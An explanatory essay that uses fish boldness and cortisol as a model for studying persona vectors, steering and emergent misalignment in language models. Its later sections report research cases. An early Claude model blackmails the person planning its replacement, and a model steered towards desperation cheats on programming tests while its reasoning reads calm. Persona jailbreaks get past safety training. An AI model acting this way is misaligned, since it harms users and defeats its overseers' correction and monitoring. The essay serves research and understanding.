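For individual fish, cortisol is a weaker guide. Suppose lasting differences between guppies in cortisol and in time spent in the middle of the tank correlate at −0.62, as the inherited differences do. One cortisol sample has a repeatability of 0.37, so it would correlate with a guppy's true average time in the middle at −0.62 × √0.37, or about −0.38, and account for 14% of the lasting differences between fish in that behaviour. A single behavioural test would account for 30% even if its repeatability were only 0.30. Repeating the behavioural test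 is therefore a better way to find out which guppies are bold. The hormone sample is still useful because it does not share the behavioural test's flaws. If a tank is so bright that it frightens every fish, a second test there will not reveal the problem.

Coping-style theory has a mixed record on new predictions. It correctly predicted that LR trout would win contests and keep to their routines in a maze, but its predictions about attacks on intruders failed. Most of these predictions came from the behaviour of rats and mice and required no knowledge of hormones. Barreto and colleagues did test a prediction about cortisol itself, that implants would speed up forgetting in unselected trout, and it held. The prediction that cortisol would make bluegill sunfish explore more, a sign of boldness, failed.

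The clearest evidence comes from intervention experiments, in which trout with cortisol implants lose more fights. To support attributing a broad trait, however, a treatment should shift all the behaviours the trait name covers. The treatments tried in fish have had narrower effects, and neither extra tryptophan nor buspirone shifted the full set of behaviours that distinguish proactive from reactive fish.

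A shared mechanism could also justify grouping behaviours that look unrelated. So far, though, the physiological evidence mostly suggests that "bold" covers several traits, which weakens the original claim. Of the two laboratories that bred zebrafish for boldness, only one found a change in cortisol. In guppies, how quickly a fish left a shelter was largely separate from the genetic axis that included cortisol.

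### Four views of what a trait is

How much these gaps matter depends on what biologists mean when they attribute a trait to an animal. Many behavioural ecologists want only a reliable description of behaviour. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, define personality, or temperament, as consistent behaviour and deliberately leave out any underlying disposition. They compare it with body size, which biologists can measure from a bird's wing, leg or beak without assuming a hidden tendency behind all three.

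This position has much in its favour. Being caught by a predator removes a bold stickleback from the population whatever its cortisol level, so ecologists can study how boldness affects survival, and whether offspring inherit it, without taking blood. The circularity worry also loses its force, because the ecologist is describing what the fish tends to do, not proposing a hidden cause. Réale and colleagues do not oppose studying mechanisms. In their model, genes affect hormones and nerves, which affect behaviour, and they expect causal models of human personality to be very useful to people who study animals.

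Their approach does require precise labels. Réale and colleagues define boldness as an individual's reaction to a risky situation that is not new, and exploration as its reaction to a new situation. By these definitions, feeding in a strange tank measures exploration, although many fish researchers use it to measure boldness. When two repeatable tests rank the same fish differently, Réale and colleagues can treat them as tests of two traits. They have no deeper standard for deciding which test shows "real" boldness and do not think they need one.

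Stress physiologists such as Koolhaas and Øverli define a coping style as a joint pattern of behaviour and physiology, so cortisol is part of the trait itself. A joint pattern is less likely to arise by accident than a consistent score on one test, and it lets researchers infer physiology from behaviour or behaviour from physiology. A farmer could then use a fish's behaviour to predict something about its health and growth. But the inference works only if researchers agree on the direction in advance, and they disagree about whether proactive fish should release more cortisol or less. It is also unclear how to classify a fish whose behaviour and physiology stop matching, as happened in the transported trout, where the outcomes of fights reversed but the difference in cortisol remained.

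In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed a similar problem with human traits. No single observation settles whether a person is anxious, so they asked how a researcher could defend the claim that a test measures anxiety. They called a postulated attribute like anxiety a construct. A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

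In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Of the two traits, only anxiety fits all of these results, and the researcher can reach that conclusion without examining any internal mechanism.

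Cronbach and Meehl, then, consider a mechanism helpful but not essential. In their example of temperature, people first judged heat by touch, then found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with their judgements and gave more regular results. The theory of moving molecules later explained why. People already had some reason to trust thermometers before that theory, and it gave them more. By this standard, the link between cortisol and dominance in trout supports the idea of coping styles, and the failed predictions count against it. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers some choice about which part of the network to revise after a failure, but they don't allow them to keep a claim despite repeated negative results.

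Borsboom thinks this account puts the emphasis in the wrong place. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he jokes that psychologists have a "nomological sketchwork", since their theories are too vague to give a construct a definite meaning. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes the simpler rule that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

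Some zebrafish might keep still in a bare arena only because they are weak swimmers. Weak swimmers might also lose fights, reach food late and find a strange tank more stressful. Their arena scores would then correlate with most of the things expected of shyness, although fear did not cause the stillness. Borsboom and colleagues would call the arena test invalid as a measure of fear, however good the correlations looked. They recommend studying the processes by which an attribute affects the test score, so they give more importance to mechanisms than the other three groups do.

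Their rule is also hard to satisfy. If cortisol exists and makes fish keep still, the arena test is a valid measure of cortisol, but that does not make it a valid measure of boldness. Someone would also have to show either that boldness exists as a further attribute or that boldness in this species is a weak cortisol response. In an earlier article, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that an attribute can explain differences between people without being a cause within any one of them. Individual sticklebacks were shyer on days when they had released more cortisol, but fish that consistently released more were not consistently shyer. A relationship can also hold between individuals but not within them, so even if boldness makes some fish feed sooner than others, it may not be what made a particular fish feed today.

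The male swordtails differed repeatably in how far they swam and how much of the tank they used, and the more active ones released, if anything, more cortisol. Réale and colleagues could call this a trait, perhaps exploration. Koolhaas would not find the proactive pattern he described in 1999. Cronbach and Meehl would either look for more connections or change the prediction about cortisol, then test the revised version on new fish. Borsboom would want to know what makes some males swim further, which a correlation with cortisol, positive or negative, does not explain.

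### Whether boldness needs a physical basis

Boldness resembles what philosophers call a disposition, a property defined by what its owner would do in certain circumstances. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the irregular atomic structure of glass as the basis of the vase's fragility, and discusses whether there could also be "bare" dispositions with no basis at all. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, argues that any physical object with a disposition must have it because of some intrinsic characteristic. One objection he considers comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought two objects could share all their intrinsic properties and still have different dispositions.

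Biologists already expect lasting differences between fish to have physical causes, so a biologist who accepts that two trout differ consistently in the same surroundings also accepts that the difference has some physical basis. Learning that boldness has one therefore adds almost nothing to its credibility. Identifying the physical difference responsible is more informative, because researchers can measure it, change it and compare it across behaviours.

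Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition causes anything itself. In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from it, and do not themselves cause anything. On their view, a vase breaks because of its atomic structure, and its fragility is not an additional cause. Kistler contrasts this with David Armstrong's view that a disposition is identical to its basis and therefore just as much a cause. Kistler himself holds that a disposition can be distinct from its basis and still contribute to what happens.

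Armstrong identifies a trout's boldness with the physical difference that makes it bold, so on his view anyone who discovers that difference has discovered the boldness. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson hold that the physical difference causes the behaviour but is distinct from the boldness, so "it fed because it is bold" means only that some such difference is present. Both views imply that changing the physical difference would change the behaviour, so no experiment on cortisol will decide between them.

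The distinction between a trait and its basis matters in practice when one trait has several bases. Glass, ice and a dry biscuit are all fragile, although their structures have little in common, and many philosophers take such cases to show that a disposition is distinct from any particular basis. Likewise, one trout might be bold because its kidney cells produce little cortisol, and another because it burns energy quickly and is often hungry. The basis may also differ between species. Réale and colleagues describe rhesus macaques that take more risks, including dangerous leaps between trees, when they have less of serotonin's breakdown product in their spinal fluid. LR trout, which researchers usually class as proactive, have more often shown higher serotonin turnover in the brain than HR trout. Spinal fluid and brain tissue are not directly comparable, but the contrast does not support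 a single chemical basis for risk-taking in vertebrates.

A mechanism would be hard to find if a trait had several physiological bases. Suppose boldness correlates with cortisol at −0.6 in half the fish in a population and not at all in the other half, and the two halves are otherwise alike. The correlation in the whole population would be −0.3. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.6 with about 20 fish, the number of males in the swordtail study, but needs about 85 to detect −0.3. Failing to find a link with cortisol in a small study is therefore weak evidence that boldness is not a real trait. If a trait can have several bases, a mechanism established in trout also does not support attributing a trait of the same name to guppies, and researchers would have to show the mechanism again there.

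The idea that a trait can have several physiological bases can become an excuse, since a biologist whose preferred mechanism fails can always say that boldness must work some other way. Kistler discusses this problem using the old theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. The theory implied that bodies should weigh less after burning, but measurements showed that they became heavier, and defenders could save it only by giving phlogiston a negative mass. Physicists can reasonably say that a falling body has a tendency to fall faster than it does, because they can detect the air friction that slows it without relying on the fall itself. Similarly, someone who claims that a fish's boldness has a different mechanism should have evidence for that mechanism beyond the failure of the first explanation.

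### Objections to biological evidence

Cortisol does much more than respond to threats, so a high level in a shy fish may have nothing to do with its shyness. Cortisol could still cause shyness, since a cause can have many effects, but a high level alone is weak evidence that it does. Experimenters have to intervene on the hormone and rule out its other effects, either by checking whether appetite or general health changed too, or by blocking one receptor, as DiBattista and colleagues did with RU486. A claim about cortisol acting through a particular receptor in a particular part of the brain would be better still.

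A mechanism can also be real while the trait name attached to it is wrong. HR trout respond more strongly to ACTH than LR trout do, whatever their behaviour is called. The behaviour is harder to name, since an LR trout that stays in its cage could be called shy or rigid. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers who use the word "aggressiveness", one for open assault only and the other for repressed hostility as well. Evidence that persuades the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2013) raise a similar question in the subtitle of *Animal personality*, "What are behavioural ecologists measuring?"

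Researchers can test a trait name by finding a prediction that the alternatives do not share. If the still zebrafish are frightened, they should move normally in a familiar tank, while weak swimmers should be slow there too. If the zebrafish that stay near the front of the tank are bold, they should also take risks with a model predator, whereas tame fish might be calm only around people. Researchers who cannot find such a prediction can use a literal label, such as "time spent still in a bare arena", which is unlikely to be wrong but does little to help predict what the fish will do elsewhere.

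The last objection is that biological detail can make an explanation more convincing to readers without making it any better. In experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, participants rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones repeated it in other words, which is the fault critics find in "because it is bold". Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of the bad explanations among novices and students but not among neuroscience experts. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports, from earlier research, that people also prefer explanations that include an empty label for the phenomenon. Biases like these could make both "bold" and "bold because of its cortisol" seem like better explanations than they are.

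Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing, but the effect is probably modest. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. In their classroom experiment, though, 887 students each rated one explanation of a single finding on a scale from −2 to 2, and the good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that attempts to repeat two well-known results had largely failed. In their own experiments, people judged the same neuroscience study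 sound or unsound depending on whether it agreed with what they already believed.

Good biological evidence should still count. In the experiment by Väth and colleagues, people at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, though the gap was small. A sensible precaution is to replace the chemical's name with "state X" and check what evidence remains. "HR trout lose more fights, and raising state X makes ordinary trout lose more fights" still describes an experiment, but the claim that one zebrafish line is shy because three genes for state X are more active in its brain does not.

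### Tests for a claim of mechanistic grounding

Cortisol in trout comes closest to passing the tests below, but nobody has yet shown that blocking it narrows the gap between HR and LR fish in fights. A claim that an internal state grounds a trait should meet these conditions:

1. Researchers can measure the state without using the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and individuals keep roughly the same rank on both when researchers test them again.
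2. Researchers predict the direction of the effect in advance, for a situation that played no part in defining the trait.
3. Changing the state within its natural range changes the behaviour, and removing the natural difference in the state reduces the difference in behaviour between individuals.
4. The same change affects the other behaviours that the trait name covers, and leaves unrelated functions such as appetite mostly alone.
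5. The evidence favours the chosen trait name over at least one plausible rival, such as weak swimming or tameness.
6. The claim still adds something to what repeated behavioural tests show after a reader replaces the biological terms with neutral ones.

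## Finding and steering traits inside language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. People attribute traits to these models when they call them helpful, humorous or sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), just as they do when they call a trout bold. Researchers can examine the internal states behind a model's behaviour far more closely than those behind a fish's. If they have a copy of the model, they can record every number it computes while answering a question, change some of those numbers and ask the same question again.

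A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of stages, called layers. Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers. Researchers treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If answers that show a trait tend to lie in one part of that space and answers without it in another, the direction from the second group to the first is the trait's persona vector.

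### How to make a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, in *Persona Vectors*, and demonstrated the method on sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination, which is the tendency to make up facts. The method starts from a description of the trait in plain words. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed it to make a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

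1. They described altruistic answers as ones that emphasise benefiting other people, often at a cost to the speaker, without expecting anything in return.
2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
3. They put one of five altruistic or five selfish instructions in front of each dilemma, which gave 500 combinations, and collected Qwen's answers.
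4. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism.
5. They kept a pair of answers only if the one written under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the one written under the selfish instruction scored below 50.
6. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer, subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one in each pair, and took the mean of these differences.

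For one layer, the result is:

v = (1/n) × Σ (P_i − N_i)

Here n is the number of pairs that passed the filter, and P_i and N_i are the average activations of the altruistic and selfish answers in pair i. Sun and Zhang worked mostly with layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and two pairs of answers passed the filter. The altruistic answers are at (6, 4) and (8, 6), and the selfish ones are at (2, 1) and (4, 3). The group averages are (7, 5) and (3, 2), so the persona vector is v = (4, 3), with length √(4² + 3²) = 5.

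The judge's scores help decide which answers define the trait, so the vector is not fully independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Pottinger and Carrick could measure a trout's cortisol without knowing anything about its behaviour. A persona vector is closer to Wong's zebrafish lines, where researchers sorted the fish by behaviour and then looked for differences inside them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) report in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that Chen's team checked GPT-4.1-mini's scores against human ratings. Zeng's team also found that a different judge gave similar results for three traits. These checks make the scores more credible, although two language models can share the same mistakes.

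### Reading a trait and changing it

Once researchers have the vector, they can use projection to measure the trait in a new answer without a judge. They multiply the answer's activations by the matching numbers in the vector, add the products and divide by the vector's length. An answer at (5, 4) in the toy model has a projection of (5 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 6.4. The selfish average has a projection of 3.6 and the altruistic average 8.6, so the new answer is slightly nearer the altruistic average.

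To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + β × v

With β = 0.5, the answer at (5, 4) moves to (7, 5.5) and its projection rises to 8.9. A negative β moves it the other way. The researchers change the projection directly, so the experiment tests whether the later layers turn that change into different text.

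Researchers can also measure traits before the model writes anything. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, made vectors for 16 traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They projected the model's activation at the last token of a chatbot's standing instructions onto each vector to predict the chatbot's personality. Participants who designed chatbots misjudged these measurements for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues concluded that people are poor at anticipating how a chatbot will behave. This follows only if the measurements accurately predict its behaviour in conversation; otherwise, the participants could have been right and the measurements wrong.

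### Altruism and forgiveness in games

Sun and Zhang tested their vector on six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge's ratings and the projections. Answers written without instructions scored about the same on both as those written under selfish instructions. Qwen may be self-interested by default, or the vector may capture altruism without capturing its opposite.

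Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average in the Dictator Game. When steered at β = 3, it gave as much as $55. Its reasons also changed, and the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer, compared with 0.02 times without steering. The dollar amounts are better evidence than the ratings. GPT-4.1-mini extracted them from the answers, but reading a number requires much less judgement than rating altruism.

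The vector is the average gap between altruistic and selfish answers, so β = 3 pushes the model three times as far as the instructions did on average. That is probably farther than the model goes by itself. The cortisol implants in trout had a similar weakness, because they kept the hormone high for far longer than a normal stress response would. A push of β = 1 or less is a better test of whether ordinary differences along this direction affect generosity.

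Steering away from altruism worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but below that it offered more money in two of the games. Chen's team had also found that steering towards a trait works better than steering away from it. At high strengths in either direction, the model's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

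When Sun and Zhang used a vector to steer the model towards forgiveness, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In a game where the other player had already betrayed its trust, the model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and then sent a cautious $30 or so. The vector had mainly changed how the model wrote about forgiveness, so a study that relied on the judge alone would have wrongly reported that the steering worked.

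### Big Five scores from activations

Psychologists often describe human personality with five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers have given language models questionnaires that measure these traits, but small changes in the wording of an item can shift the scores considerably. To avoid this, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, calculated the scores from the models' activations.

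They collect answers under three prompts, one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. A judge scores the first two sets from 0 to 100. The neutral answers get no score from the judge, and their activations determine where they fall between the other two:

c = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)

score = s_neg + c × (s_pos − s_neg)

Here v_p is the vector from the average activations under the discouraging prompt to the average under the promoting prompt, and v_n is the vector from the same starting point to the neutral average. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The judge's average scores under the promoting and discouraging prompts are s_pos and s_neg.

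If the toy vector represents agreeableness and the neutral answers average (5, 4), then v_n is (2, 2) and c is (2 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 25 = 0.56. If the judge scores are 10 at the low end and 90 at the high end, the model's agreeableness is 10 + 0.56 × 80, or about 55.

Ma and colleagues report that, across a range of models, these vector-based scores change much less than questionnaire scores when the wording or the assigned role changes. But repeatability also requires lasting differences between models, and a method that gave every model the same score would be stable without showing any. The scores would be more convincing if models that scored higher on agreeableness also behaved more agreeably in tests that were not used to make the vector.

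The formula also assumes that the two extremes lie at opposite ends of one line. Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness is not simply the reverse of altruism in Qwen. If so, a neutral answer could score low for altruism because it lacks altruistic features, even though it is not selfish. Ma and colleagues restrict c to between 0 and 1, so a model whose ordinary answers lie beyond either extreme would get that extreme's score.

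They also derive some consequences of treating traits as straight directions. For example, if the vectors for two traits point in opposing directions, no mixture of them can express both traits strongly. The proofs assume that adding a trait's vector brings the trait close to its maximum, which does not hold for every trait.

### Traits that respond and traits that resist

According to *PERSONA* (2026), adding a vector for carelessness with a coefficient of 1 raised a model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100. The inventiveness score rose from 63.3 to 88.4 with steering. The score for "dependable" was already near the maximum without steering. Even strong steering had little effect on "self-interested", perhaps because safety training had worked against that trait.

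Zeng and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if answers scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started low and its score barely changed, or if the model would not produce examples of it.

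| Kind of trait | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 17 | 10 steerable, 6 natural, 1 intractable | 10 steerable, 6 natural, 1 intractable |
| General, such as sarcasm | 19 | 16 steerable, 3 natural | 7 steerable, 7 natural, 4 intractable |
| Primary teaching, such as patience | 8 | 2 steerable, 6 natural | 1 steerable, 7 natural |
| Task completion, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 9 natural | 9 natural |

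(The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the usual method could not produce a vector for "evil".)

The steering vectors added little to this map, most of which could have come from ordinary behavioural tests. Zeng and colleagues predicted each trait's category without steering, mainly from whether its starting score reached 70. Their predictions matched the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some agreement is inevitable because the starting score is part of how the categories are defined.

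Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two general traits at once, for all 171 pairs. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 each trait scored more than 20 points lower than when the model was steered towards it alone. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits, and they conclude that a model's default traits act as an anchor. The definitions of natural and steerable traits explain part of this pattern. A natural trait gains at most about 10 points from steering, so it could lose that whole gain without counting as a failure, whereas a steerable trait often has much more to lose.

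The "evil" vector came from a version of gpt-oss-20b that another developer had trained further so that it would produce the examples the original refused to write. Zeng and colleagues added the vector to the original model, whose answers then averaged 62 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 44. A spread that wide means that most answers scored near 0 or 100. When the model still refused, it usually did so in the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

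Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks an important control, steering with random vectors of the same length. This would show how much of an effect comes from the particular direction and how much from disturbing the model at all. Hallucination was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, and a model with disturbed activations might make up more facts whatever the direction of the vector. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so in half of the study the model scored its own answers.

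Steering can also damage other abilities. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested steering against unwanted traits. Subtracting a trait's vector brought the trait below 6% in every model, and coherence, a measure of whether the answers still made sense, stayed above 89% in all but one case. The exception was a Llama model steered away from hallucination at a coefficient of 3, where coherence fell to 40%. The vectors also seemed to overlap with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This overlap made the models safer in most runs, but not in one Llama run on sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run. Steering that alters refusals along with sycophancy is like a drug that changes a trout's appetite along with its aggression, because both make it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to one trait.

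Successful steering also does not show that researchers have found the model's only representation of a trait. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering evidence cannot identify one vector as the correct one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows the vectors through a model's training, accordingly treats them as a summary of what the model represents, not a full account of the mechanism.

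### The Assistant Axis

Developers train most chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the same models can write as a pirate, a ghost or a lawyer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates the assistant from other characters. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B 275 roles each, and collected 1,200 answers per role by pairing five instructions with 240 questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the model had taken on the role in each answer, then averaged the activations from the answers where it had.

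Lu and colleagues then found the main axes of variation among the roles, with much the same calculation that gave the main genetic axis in guppies. The first axis was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles, each model's ordinary answers, written without a role, lay within 0.03 of the consultant end. They obtained the Assistant Axis itself by subtracting the average of the fully adopted roles from the average of the ordinary answers.

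Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer without steering but claimed to have been born in São Paulo with steering. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona to get around its safety training. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. The steered models usually answered with harmless suggestions instead of refusing.

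Position on the axis also changed during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position but only about 10% of the change from its previous position, which suggests that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. In this respect, position on the axis is more like a cortisol level than a coping style, because it describes the model's state at that point in the conversation. A trait would have to show up as a difference between models facing the same messages.

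Distance from the assistant end only partly predicted harmful behaviour. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection on the axis and adjusted the activations to reach it whenever their projection fell below, a method they call activation capping. In the toy model, suppose that v = (4, 3) is the Assistant Axis and that the minimum is 5. An answer at (3, 2) has a projection of 3.6, so capping moves it 1.4 along the axis, to (4.12, 2.84). An answer at (7, 5) has a projection of 8.6, so capping leaves it unchanged, whereas constant steering would move it too. But the minimum that worked best was close to the average projection of the model's ordinary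 assistant answers, so capping still alters many of those.

In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and minimum values and chose the one that did best on these tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The improvement is still large, and capping is a milder intervention than pushing the activations to three times the usual gap, because it holds them within a range the models already used.

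### Emotion concepts and steering towards desperation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied something closer to a stress response. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and found the pattern of activations that went with each emotion.

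The researchers then tested these emotion vectors on new text. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number in the message changed, so the vectors were not simply responding to emotional words.

Activation of the vector for "desperate" behaved much like the level of a stress hormone when the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and was highest when the model was reasoning about a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It fell once the shortcut worked.

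Steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often, and steering towards calm made it cheat less. The two vectors had the same effects on blackmail in a fictional office scenario, where an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Without steering, that version did so 22% of the time. Anthropic reports that the released model rarely does.

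These experiments are better evidence than a correlation that desperation plays a causal role, just as the cortisol implants were for defeat in trout. The state can also affect behaviour without appearing in the text. When steered towards desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so a judge who read only the text might not have noticed anything unusual. Anthropic adds that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

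Other emotions do not fit a single scale from calm to stressed. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company, leaving it nothing to threaten with. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, even though it might seem the same as increasing calm. Steering towards calm also has a drawback. *What can AI teach us about emotions*, an account of the study in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, reports that activating the happy, loving and calm patterns led to sycophancy.

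A direction that predicts behaviour may not control it. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a direction that could be read from one model's activations in a blackmail scenario but barely changed the rate of blackmail when added or subtracted. Steering along a different direction, from calm to desperate, did change the rate. Blackmail fell from 67% to 13% with steering towards calm and rose to 80% with steering towards desperation. At twice that strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most answers coherent, while random directions of the same strength reduced the output to nonsense. The 53-trait study lacked this kind of random-direction control. However, the post's author was only about 80% confident in the steering effect.

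The emotion vectors may also represent emotion in the text rather than a disposition of the model. Anthropic's researchers made them from stories about invented characters, and the "desperate" vector became active when the model read another person's desperate emails. They found that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is about to write, including a story character's, and do not persistently track the model's own emotional state. Steering towards desperation could therefore work by making the model write as a desperate character would.

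Sun and Zhang made a second altruism vector from scenarios in which the model predicted how generous another player would be. Steering with it changed these predictions more than steering with the original altruism vector did, so the two were at least partly separate. Researchers could make a similar comparison for desperation, with one vector from stories about other people and another from tasks in which the model itself was failing. If only the second changed how often the model cheated, that vector would represent more than the emotion in general. To find a trait comparable to a trout's cortisol response, researchers would also need to make several models repeatedly fail at the same tasks and see whether desperation consistently rose more in some than in others.

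## Traits trained into language models, and how far the comparison with fish holds

The nearest equivalent of selective breeding for a language model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. If every example shows the same behaviour, researchers can test the model on matters the examples did not cover and look for a correlated response. As a control, they train another copy of the model on similar examples without that behaviour.

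### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn about them. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behaviour that is harmful or contrary to what a model's developers intended.

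*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control models from that work. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the users had openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the original test questions, so flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind the code matters, because writing a flawed example for a class does not imply malice.

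The size of the effect depends on the questions, much as a fish's boldness score depends on the tank it is tested in. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Models trained on hidden flaws also do not always give more misaligned answers than models trained on requested flaws. In Nadaf's own experiments with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for hidden flaws and 4.5% to 8.0% for requested flaws.

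Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers in a single subject, such as law or car maintenance, became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. The same happened in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the effect is not simply a loss of that training.

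Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment in four models with publicly available weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates, 27% to 35%, for models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

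Misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning does not always spread this way. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on harmless examples increased misaligned answers mainly in the subject of those examples. In one of the few cases where misalignment spread to another subject, training a small Llama model on safety examples raised the share of misaligned answers about privacy to 13%, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy examples.

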